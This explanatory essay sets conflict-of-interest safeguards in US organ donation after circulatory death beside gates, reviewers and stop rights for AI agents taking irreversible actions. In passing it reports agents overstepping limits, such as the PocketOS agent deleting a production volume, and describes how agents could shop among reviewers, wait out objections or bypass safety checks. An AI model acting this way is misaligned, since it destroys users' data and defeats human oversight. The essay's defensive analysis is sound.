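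The OPO's survival depends on its results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies OPOs, ranks them by their numbers of donors and transplants relative to the number of suitable deaths in their region. Under rules adopted in 2020, an OPO in the top tier keeps its territory, one in the second tier has to compete for it, and one in the third tier loses its certification. CMS (2026) plans to begin acting against OPOs in the lower two tiers once a revised rule, which it expected in late 2026, takes effect.

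The measure divides donors by deaths, so it leaves out patients who recover, and an OPO does not lower its rate by stopping for one. But the OPO gets no credit for stopping either, while every completed donation raises its rate. In the formula, the target adds to *B* but does not increase the OPO's share of *L*.

Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) differ widely in how much they rely on donation after circulatory death (DCD). In a New York University analysis reported by The Republic, DCD supplied more than half of the donors at 24 OPOs and as few as 11% at others. The OPOs' association attributes some of the difference to hospital resources, because small and rural hospitals may be less familiar with the extra steps. So the variation alone is not evidence of pressure. But if the association is right, some hospitals handle these cases with little experience.

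### The Kentucky case

In October 2021 a hospital in Richmond, Kentucky, prepared to recover organs from Anthony Thomas "T.J." Hoover, a 36-year-old man who had taken a drug overdose. Natasha Miller, who was there to preserve the organs for the local OPO, told NPR in 2024 that Hoover was thrashing and crying when staff brought him into the operating room. She said the surgeon refused to go on, and the OPO's coordinator then called a supervisor, who told the coordinator to find another doctor. The recovery did not go ahead. Hoover survived, but with lasting problems with speech, memory and movement.

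The OPO, then called Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates, said the account misrepresented the case and denied ever pressuring staff to recover organs from living patients. It has since merged with an Ohio organization to form Network for Hope.

If Miller's account is right, nobody had yet tried to declare Hoover dead, so the separation of roles did not stop the process. The recovery surgeon stopped it, although he belonged to the side that wanted the organs. A rule that let only disinterested people object would have barred his objection.

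The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) then reviewed 351 cases in which somebody had authorized donation but the OPO had not completed it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the results on 21 July 2025:

- 103 of the cases (29%) had concerning features.
- In 73 cases, patients had neurological signs that HHS considered incompatible with donation.
- At least 28 patients may not have been dead when procurement began.

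HHS blamed poor neurological assessments, weak coordination with hospital teams, questionable consent practices and misclassified causes of death, particularly after overdoses. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called it "horrifying" that hospitals had let organ procurement begin while patients showed signs of life. HHS also said that OPTN had examined the Hoover case earlier and closed it without action. OPTN's committees draw many of their members from OPOs and transplant hospitals, so the people who reviewed the case had the same conflict of roles.

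HRSA ordered corrective measures. *Reforms to Organ Procurement Oversight for Donations After Circulatory Death* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, lists mandatory reporting, a procedure that lets anyone halt a donation, and a threat to decertify the OPO if it didn't comply. Barry Massa, Network for Hope's chief executive, replied that patient safety was the organization's top priority and that it would work with the government on better policies.

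HRSA reviewed only cases that did not end in donation, so 29% is not the share of all donors at risk. The sample leaves out completed donations, where an undetected mistake would have done the most harm, and overrepresents cases in which somebody or something stopped the process. The figure of 28 is ambiguous because every DCD patient is alive when the OPO starts its preparations, and the announcement didn't specify whether "procurement" meant those preparations or the surgery. Since none of the 351 patients became donors, the review is best read as a record of near misses, some of them very serious.

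Critics have mostly attacked how the story spread. Undark's *Misinformation About the End of Life Is Harming Organ Donation* (2025) argues that concern about patient safety has turned into alarmism and that news outlets should correct the record to save lives. This warning about headlines is fair, but it doesn't rebut the case review's findings. Other observers think officials blamed the wrong institution. Jason Vannatta, who has worked on donation cases for 30 years and at 29 OPOs, wrote in a comment published by OPTN that the largest problem nationwide was hospitals' failure to assess and document neurological function before withdrawing life support. He argued that holding OPOs solely responsible cannot work because they don't manage the withdrawal or declare death.

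Another commenter, Michael Davis, who has worked around transplant surgery for more than two decades, thought too many OPOs pursued DCD patients aggressively. Both commenters can be right, because a careless assessment by the hospital gives an eager coordinator more room to push.

The problem may have extended beyond Kentucky, but this is less certain. Pope (2025), in slides for a talk at the Cleveland Clinic, calls Hoover "not unique" and refers to dozens of cases across the country. HRSA reported patterns of risk at several OPOs, including inconsistent assessments and confusion about who was responsible for what. Neither source gives a national rate.

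### What the 2026 rules changed

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services issued new guidance in March 2026, after reports that some organ procurement organizations (OPOs) had rushed families. Hospitals must give every patient full life-saving treatment, whether or not the patient might become a donor. OPOs may not influence when life support is withdrawn or when death is declared. Crowell & Moring's *New Federal Guidance for Organ Procurement* explains that both decisions belong solely to the patient's attending physician or another hospital physician the hospital designates. Inspectors must now cite a violation even if the OPO has already corrected it.

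The guidance therefore applies the separation of roles to the decision that leads to death as well as to the declaration of death. The OPOs' association had already adopted the same principle in its December 2025 guidelines, which describe withdrawal as a decision for the healthcare team and the family alone, entirely independent of donation (AOPO, 2025).

OPTN's August 2026 policy, which also introduced the five-minute minimum wait, lets anyone involved in a DCD case call an "unplanned pause" at any time from the authorization of donation until surgeons clamp the main artery to begin removing organs. Those who can call one include the patient (if conscious), the person who makes decisions for the patient, hospital staff, the transplant teams, OPO staff and outside contractors. When someone calls a pause, the OPO must suspend the process, stop offering the organs to recipients and inform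 everyone involved.

An unplanned pause requires an unresolved difference of opinion about whether the patient meets the hospital's criteria for withdrawing life support. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network added the word "unresolved" after commenters worried that organ procurement organizations would have to report every routine check. The draft policy gives examples of what does and does not count as an unplanned pause.

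| Situation | Unplanned pause? |
| --- | --- |
| A nurse fears that anti-seizure drugs are hiding brain function, but the doctor won't overturn the previous shift's decision | Yes |
| An OPO coordinator sees signs of increased brain function during a lung examination, and the physician dismisses them as reflexes | Yes |
| After an overdose, the attending doctor wants to delay, but the OPO coordinator insists on going ahead | Yes |
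| The patient opens his eyes and follows commands, and everyone agrees to stop | No, because nobody disagrees |
| A relative wants to cancel a registered donor's donation | No, because the dispute is about authorization |

The second example is important because the objection comes from the coordinator, whose employer wants the organs. The policy restricts who may permit the irreversible step but lets anyone stop it. This makes sense because a stake in going ahead does not give anyone a reason to stop it needlessly.

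The fourth example shows a weakness in the reporting. A patient waking up eight hours into the donation process is very strong evidence that the original prognosis was wrong, yet the OPO does not have to report the case as a pause. The new policy requires OPOs to record the outcome for every patient with an authorization, including those who donate nothing. But this case will apparently be recorded as a donation that failed "for other reasons", while a less serious case in which two people argued will go to the patient-safety system.

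For unplanned pauses, the OPO must report within 72 hours of the start or 24 hours of the resolution, whichever comes first. The draft had required a report within 24 hours of the request. With the new deadline, an OPO can describe a short pause and its outcome in a single report.

HRSA had also suggested automatic triggers, such as a change in brainstem reflexes or in the score doctors use to grade a coma. OPTN's working group rejected them because a patient's signs can change without real recovery. Instead, the OPO and the hospital's team must confirm that withdrawal is still appropriate at least every 12 hours, and again within the two hours before it happens. This compromise leaves more to human judgement, so a scheduled conversation may achieve less than a trigger would in a hospital where staff overlook or explain away the signs.

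The OPO and the hospital may also assess the same patient differently. The draft made OPOs responsible for ensuring accurate assessments, but commenters objected that OPO staff are not trained to validate a hospital's examination. Under the final text, the OPO must document the assessments accurately and escalate any conflict "within the OPO", which brings in a more senior person from the same organization that has a stake in the outcome.

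A similar problem arises when a pause ends. The OPO and the hospital's team work out together whether the patient still meets the criteria, and the OPO must convene everyone involved, including the person who objected. But the policy lets each OPO write its own procedure for deciding whether the process can resume. In her comment to OPTN on the draft, Claire Morgan asked who decides that a concern has been resolved, and warned that the task could fall to a poorly trained contractor. She wanted a manager employed by the OPO to sign off on every restart. A manager would be easier to hold accountable than a contractor, but has at least as much reason to care about the OPO's performance. A hospital doctor outside the case would be a better choice.

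An anonymous commenter raised the opposite concern, that staff who disagreed with donation could use a pause to obstruct the wishes of a patient or family. Crystal Bibbee proposed limiting a pause to six hours. The American Society of Transplantation (2026) shared the safety concerns and supported the aim but asked for clarification of several points. OPTN restricted what a pause can be about, so nobody can use one to reopen the question of consent, but it set no time limit.

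### When may an OPO talk to the family?

The new policy loosens one part of the separation. Previously, an OPO could not raise donation with the family until the family had decided to withdraw life support. Now it can do so once the healthcare team has begun end-of-life discussions with them. The OPO must confirm this with the team and document it.

OPTN's working group thought the old rule protected trust but left families to make difficult decisions at the last minute. The delay could also disrupt plans the family had already made, adding to their grief. A family that hears about donation earlier has more time to ask questions and learn how donation would affect the last hours, for example where life support would be withdrawn. The group considered letting hospitals and organ procurement organizations (OPOs) choose the moment together in each case, but rejected this as too vague.

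The argument against the change is that it brings donation into a decision that is still open. A relative who is undecided about life support may find it easier to agree if someone else could benefit, and an OPO employee can exert that pressure without saying anything improper. The old rule made such influence difficult by fixing the order of events. The new rule states an aim, that the decision to withdraw treatment "should not be influenced" by donation, but gives an inspector little to check. OPTN asked the public how it could detect undue influence, received few answers and left the question for later.

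The change also fits poorly with CMS guidance that families need time to process their loss before donation decisions begin. An early conversation gives them more time to think about donation, but less time to process their loss before the subject comes up. A hospital could reduce the conflict by having its own staff ask whether the family wants to hear from the OPO yet, and by recording the reasons for withdrawing treatment before that conversation. The record would make any later change in those reasons visible, though it would not prove that donation had no influence.

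### Why an agent should not certify its own deletion

Developers often train models with rewards for completing tasks, and delaying a deletion can leave a task unfinished. An AI agent trained this way can behave as though *B* were greater than zero, even though it earns no fee and faces no decertification. The agent also bears none of the loss if a company's database disappears. In Zhang's controlled test, agents overstepped their authority about equally often whether or not the forbidden action would do direct harm, roughly as one would expect if the size of *L* had little effect on their choices.

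At PocketOS, the agent filled every role, from judging that the deletion was safe to carrying it out. The same agent would have answered a question like "Are you sure this is safe?", based on the same mistaken belief.

There is also direct evidence that language models are lenient towards their own work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had models compare answers to the same questions. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias.

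Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether language models favor their own writing because they recognize it. The models judged summaries of news articles and, separately, tried to identify which ones they had written. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained weaker models to recognize their own summaries better, the models also favored those summaries more. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though the training could have changed other things too.

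A model that favours its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates these explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where researchers can check which answer is correct. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer anyway, and these are the cases that matter for irreversible actions. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

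The closest evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which tested models as monitors of code and tool calls. A model was more likely to approve a risky action when the action appeared in its own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling the model that it had written the action did not produce the effect. This is encouraging because a company can easily run the review in a fresh session. The finding also means that tests which show a monitor only other models' actions may overstate how well it will judge its own.

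A fresh session removes this bias but not the errors that copies of a model share, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Separating the roles therefore does not make the judgements independent, because a second model with no stake in the task can still share the agent's false belief.

### Separate credentials

Software engineers call the same principle separation of duties. In payments, for example, the employee who enters a transfer often cannot release it. Developers can start applying this to an agent by giving it a credential that allows it to request a deletion but not carry it out. The request creates a record of the exact target, and a separate service deletes that target only after an approver with a different credential has agreed.

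The division works only if the agent cannot obtain the second credential. An agent that runs on a developer's computer may be able to read the developer's saved passwords or use a browser where the developer is already logged in. A second account then adds little protection. The division also fails if the agent can add approvers, change the approval rule or switch off the service that enforces it. The administrator who can do those things should not be the person whose project the agent is trying to finish.

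Cloud companies already offer such arrangements. Microsoft's Azure Backup lets a company put certain operations under a "Resource Guard" owned by a different administrator. The backup administrator then needs the guard owner's permission to disable soft deletion or shorten how long backups are kept. Microsoft recommends keeping the guard in a separate subscription, or even a separate organization's directory, so that one stolen administrator account does not control both the backups and the guard. AWS has multi-party approval, in which a set number of people from a named team must agree before a protected operation runs.

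These services protect only the operations on a fixed list. The guard on Azure's backups will not stop a command that empties the live database, because that command is not on its list. Railway's delay failed for the same reason. The services also depend on approvers reading what they approve, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives little reason to be confident that they do. The services still prevent an agent from being the only judge of its own request and limit what anyone can do with a single stolen credential.

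### A reviewer the agent neither chooses nor briefs alone

A second approver offers little protection if the agent can ask several and keep the most favourable answer. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 11% of dangerous actions, the rate at which Anthropic's reviewing model missed the commands planted in its experiment. If an agent could submit a dangerous action to ten reviewers whose mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the figure would be lower, but repeated attempts still favour the agent. The supervisor in Miller's account allegedly wanted a more favourable answer when he told the coordinator to find another doctor.

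A refusal should therefore bind every later reviewer until something relevant changes. The system can store the target and the reason for the refusal, then attach both to any new request for the same target. An agent may rephrase a command, so the system has to match requests by what they affect, not by their wording.

Who briefs the reviewer matters as much as who the reviewer is. In OPTN's example of the nurse and the anti-seizure drugs, the second doctor relied on the previous shift's opinion and did not recheck the drugs. An approver who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position, which is another reason for the platform to supply the facts. The agent may add an explanation if it is labelled as such.

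The person who started the agent is often not the best one to approve an irreversible action, because they also want the task done and may bear only part of the loss if the data belongs to another team. A transplant patient's doctor, however honest, would be a poor judge of whether the donor is dead. The donor's doctor is better placed because they have a duty to the person who stands to lose. Similarly, the decision to delete a database should rest with its owner, even when an engineer on another project needs the space.

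In a small company, the person who wants the outcome and the person who makes the judgement may be the same. Crane could not have found a disinterested colleague for every request at PocketOS. In such cases, the platform can provide part of the separation with rules that the customer cannot waive in the moment, such as a minimum retention period for backups.

Incentives can later undo this separation. If a company rates its reviewers by how many requests they clear in an hour, it creates a new *B* for them. The same can happen if developers train a reviewing model jointly with the agent and reward both when a task succeeds. Rating a reviewer by its verdicts on both planted errors and harmless actions would count wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals.

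### A stop right for any person or process

For agents, the pause rule means that only an authorized approver can release an irreversible action, but any person or program that detects a problem can hold it. A backup service might hold the action because its last copy failed, or a monitoring program might do so because the target is still receiving traffic. The agent itself should also have the right to hold the action.

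A broad right to stop actions becomes more valuable as the number of watchers grows. If five watchers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one will stop it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But needless stops also become more common. If each watcher wrongly objects to 2% of good actions, together they will stop 9.6% of them. Both figures will be lower if the watchers rely on the same records.

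Someone also has to be able to lift a stop, and here software designers should depart from OPTN's model. Neither the agent that made the request nor a program built to complete the task should decide that the concern is resolved. The approver should see the objection, the evidence behind it and any answer to it. If nobody responds within a set time, the request should lapse without running, so that an agent can't get a dangerous action through by waiting for the objection to expire.

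An open right to stop an action can be abused. An attacker who can plant text where a monitoring model will read it might block every deletion in a company, including the removal of the attacker's own files. A log of who objected and why would help the company notice such a pattern and restrict that model's right to stop actions without weakening the right for others.

The log should also include cases in which everyone agreed to stop. If an agent proposes deleting a live database and immediately withdraws the request when a program identifies the target, the company has still learned that the agent's judgement was wrong. Under OPTN's definition of a pause, an equivalent case in a hospital would go unreported.

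## What do these safeguards cost in speed?

Every wait, second review and unresolved objection keeps an agent from finishing its task. The time a company loses depends mainly on how often its agents attempt irreversible actions.

### How often a gate would fire

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. Claude labelled each call after reading it with the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. It judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also judged that 73% of calls had a person in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step.

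The 73% is an upper bound because, when the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that it sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. It rarely made the opposite error. The figure also covers all calls, so it doesn't give the share of irreversible calls that a person approved. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

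The 0.8% is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Irreversible calls are so rare that small labelling errors matter. If Claude wrongly flagged one reversible call in 200, those errors would make up about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Claude also saw only the conversation, which often doesn't show whether a deleted file has a backup. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of harmless edits. An agent that answers customers' emails would reach an irreversible action far more often.

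### From gates to staff

Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls an hour, and 0.8% of them, or four, trigger a gate. If each gate delays the agent by five minutes and it does nothing in the meantime, 60 minutes of work takes 80 minutes.

If each review takes a person one minute, one person can serve at most 15 such agents. A company with 10,000 agents would generate 40,000 reviews an hour and need about 667 reviewers on duty. To cover nights and weekends with people who work 40 hours a week, it would have to employ about 2,800.

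In practice the company would need more reviewers, because a reviewer with 15 agents has no spare time. In a standard queueing model, requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, averaging one minute. An agent that shares a reviewer with 14 others loses about 3.3 minutes at each gate, so an hour of work takes 73 minutes. With ten agents per reviewer, the same work takes 68 minutes, but the company needs 1,000 reviewers on duty. A reviewer who handles almost one request a minute will also exceed 50 requests in little over an hour, and Anthropic's testers had severe approval fatigue by 50 requests.

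These numbers depend heavily on which actions the rule holds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old settings. A reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions ended with a question to the user.

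The table applies several rules to an agent that makes 500 calls an hour, with one minute per review.

| What a person must approve | Share of calls | Requests per hour | Agents per reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreversible calls (Anthropic) | 0.8% | 4 | 15 |
| Every call that leaves the sandbox (Trębacz and colleagues) | 7.2% | 36 | 1.7 |
| Every call that the five-class gate would hold (Waghmare and Sufi) | 22% | 109 | 0.6 |
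| Only calls that a reviewing model refuses and the agent cannot replace (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.03% | 0.15 | 400 |

The shares come from different kinds of work, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Under the five-class gate, one agent would keep almost two reviewers busy. The last rule needs almost no reviewers, but it leaves nearly every decision to a model. In a synthetic test, OpenAI's reviewing model blocked 90.3% of overeager actions, so about one in ten got through.

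Automatic reviews also take time. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's reviewing model runs directly before a tool call, so the agent has to wait for it. They expected models that reason less to be faster, but some got stuck on hard cases and took longer to reach a worse answer. If each review took five seconds, checking the 36 calls an hour that leave the sandbox would delay the agent by three minutes per hour. Cursor's model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption for the user. When Anthropic's reviewing model blocks a harmless action, the agent usually has to retry only once.

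### Making the same gates cost less time

The 80-minute figure applies to an agent that sits idle at every gate. If the agent spends a share *f* of each hold on other parts of its task, an hour of work with *g* gates of *h* minutes each takes 60 + *gh*(1 − *f*) minutes. With four five-minute gates, an agent that works through three quarters of each hold needs 65 minutes.

To use the time this way, the agent has to ask before it needs the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one busy person. In their model, each period in which a task is unfinished, each interruption and each answer adds a separate penalty. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person may answer while it keeps working. The best request to answer next depends on everything else in the queue, so requests can't be ranked well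 by scoring each one on its own. In simulations, their scheduling method reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

The model covers questions about missing information and assumes that the person always answers correctly. If a person approves a deletion early, the system also has to check that the target hasn't changed since then, as it does with a hold.

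Batching saves the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer spends half of each one-minute review working out what the agent is doing. Reviewing four requests separately takes four minutes, but reviewing them together takes two and a half, so one person can serve 24 agents instead of 15. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes batch review among its forms of oversight, on the grounds that people cannot approve each action in long chains. However, the earliest request in a batch has to wait for the others. Each request should get its own decision, since an "approve all" button makes it easy to miss a single bad action.

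A user who runs several agents may hardly notice a delay, because one agent can work while another waits. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex users, found that about two thirds of those outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during a week in June 2026. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

Keeping copies of the prior state can remove some gates. If copies made half of the held actions restorable, the agent would meet two gates an hour. An hour of work would then take 70 minutes, and one reviewer could serve 30 agents. A coding agent that mostly changes files and databases might achieve this, but an agent that mostly sends emails would save almost no time.

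### When is one gate worth its cost?

With *q* and *L* again standing for the chance of a mistake and the loss from it, let *d* be the share of wrong actions that the gate catches and *C* the cost of delay and review, including the correct actions that a reviewer refuses. The gate is worth having if

*qdL* > *C*.

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and each hour of delay costs $10. One minute of review and a five-minute hold then cost $1.83, not counting the cost of needless refusals.

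Having a person review each appointment reminder before an agent sends it to a customer is a waste of money. If one reminder in 200 is wrong and each wrong one costs $20 to fix, even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 10 cents per reminder.

But if one in 100 requests to delete a production database is wrong and the loss is $100,000, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, still saves $136 per request on average. That is more than 70 times the cost of the gate.

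A second reviewer is worth adding only if catching the errors that the first one misses saves more than the delay costs. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers to the reviewing model would have caught only another 0.57% of the dangerous commands. If the model already checks database deletions, adding a person saves another $5.70 per request on average, which is still more than the $1.83 cost of the delay. If the possible loss were $10,000, adding a person would save only 57 cents and would not be worth the delay.

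Unnecessary gates also weaken the important ones by tiring reviewers. Long sessions tired Anthropic's testers, and their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. If reviewing a stream of appointment reminders tired someone just as much, their review of each database deletion request would provide $120 less protection.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was reliable for a set number of requests and then became less so. When that number was 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through if the gate sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer. In that case 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. The result follows from Turan's assumption about fatigue, and no people took part, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the numbers.

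### When waiting does the damage

In these examples, delay costs $10 an hour. During a cyberattack, a few minutes of delay can do more harm than the mistake the safeguard would prevent.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first system they entered. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case intruders began copying data out within four minutes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by Google's security business Mandiant, reports that the median time before the first intruders handed their access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A faster handover leaves defenders less time to react, though the handover itself does no damage. But intruders in Mandiant's cases had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected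 them, so waiting another five minutes would often make little difference.

Suppose a security agent wants to disconnect a server that it believes an intruder has entered. One alarm in five is false. Disconnecting a healthy server costs $5,000, while giving a real intruder five more minutes costs $20,000. A perfect reviewer who took five minutes would save an average of $1,000 per alarm, but the delay would cost an average of $16,000, so the agent should disconnect the server at once.

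Waiting can do irreversible harm in medicine too, since a potential donor whose heart stops before a repeat brain-death examination may no longer be able to donate. In software, the emergency action is often easier to undo than the harm it prevents. If an agent disconnects a healthy server by mistake, an engineer can reconnect it in minutes. If a database is about to fail because its disk is full, the agent can move old files elsewhere instead of deleting them.

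Engineers use the term "break-glass" access for a rule that allows someone to bypass a check in an emergency. An agent's break-glass access needs tight limits because the agent may treat an ordinary obstacle as an emergency. The PocketOS agent, for example, responded to a credential mismatch by deleting a volume.

- The company should list the permitted emergency actions in advance and choose ones that it can reverse, such as disconnecting a server or suspending an account. Deleting backups should never be on the list.
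- A separate monitoring system should open the exception, so that the agent cannot declare an emergency by itself.
- The exception should end automatically after a short time, such as 15 minutes, or after a set number of actions.
- The system should alert a person immediately and let that person stop the agent.

Within a day, someone from outside the project should check whether the alarm was real, whether the agent kept to the list, and whether a milder action would have worked. The company should also count its exceptions, because if they become routine, either the ordinary gate is too slow or the monitoring system raises too many alarms.

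### Users who switch approvals off

A confirmation step prevents nothing if the user has turned it off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without approval requests, and Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. One user's rules let Codex start another Codex session with its safety checks off.

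People rely less on approvals as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some of them were still watching. Watching may be enough for work they can undo. But an agent may finish an irreversible action before the user interrupts (the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds), so watching is a poor safeguard against such actions.

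Both companies blame the interruptions, though neither reports asking users for their reasons. Anthropic says that fatigue with approvals was pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards bypassing the checks entirely. It also says that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because productive developers are more likely to choose auto mode, so the 25% figure is probably not an accurate measure of how much approvals slow developers down.

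If a gate catches a share *d* of the wrong actions it checks, and users bypass it in a share *b* of cases, it catches *d*(1 − *b*) of all wrong actions. A strict gate that catches 95% of the wrong actions it checks, but leads users to bypass it in 30% of cases, catches 66.5% overall. A faster gate that catches 89% and is bypassed in 2% of cases catches 87% overall. A company can also make some bypasses impossible. For example, Claude Code's auto mode ignores standing rules broad enough to allow any program.

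### Could backups and narrow permissions replace gates?

Some of the effort that goes into gates might prevent more loss if it went into limiting what agents can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that people stop paying attention to approval requests and that reviewing models always miss something. Access limits work even when both human and model review fail. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, however it judges the contents.

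Sandboxing, which limits what an agent can access, also reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it cut approval requests by 84% in the company's own use, and Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents contact expected internet addresses and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

Backups reduce how much a gate can save, and they don't delay the agent. Suppose a daily copy in a separate account lowers the loss from deleting the production database from $100,000 to $2,000. The inattentive reviewer then saves $2.72 per request instead of $136, not much more than the $1.83 that the gate costs.

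At PocketOS, a token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a recent copy of the data outside Railway would probably have shortened the outage. Neither would have slowed the agent's legitimate work. Test environments offer similar protection, but only if nothing inside them gives access to the live system, as the token the agent used did.

Companies should therefore set up backups and narrow permissions first, but these measures leave gaps. Backups can't undo a sent email, and a permission can restrict whom an agent emails but won't stop it from attaching the wrong salary list. Some tasks also require dangerous permissions. An agent that clears out old databases needs permission to delete them, which may also let it delete the live one.

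Backups can also fail or disappear, as Crane's seemed to. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage so that victims cannot recover. He recommends keeping backups outside the company's main account system, in storage that nobody can alter. Where that isn't possible, deleting a backup is a good candidate for a gate, because such requests are rare and the loss can be very large.

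Sandboxing is also a weaker substitute for gates than one might infer from the 84% figure. Most of the requests it removed were probably for harmless commands, since irreversible calls made up less than 1% of Anthropic's sample. An agent that sends customers four emails an hour will still send them in a sandbox that permits email. But a reviewer who no longer has to approve dozens of routine commands has more time to read those four emails.
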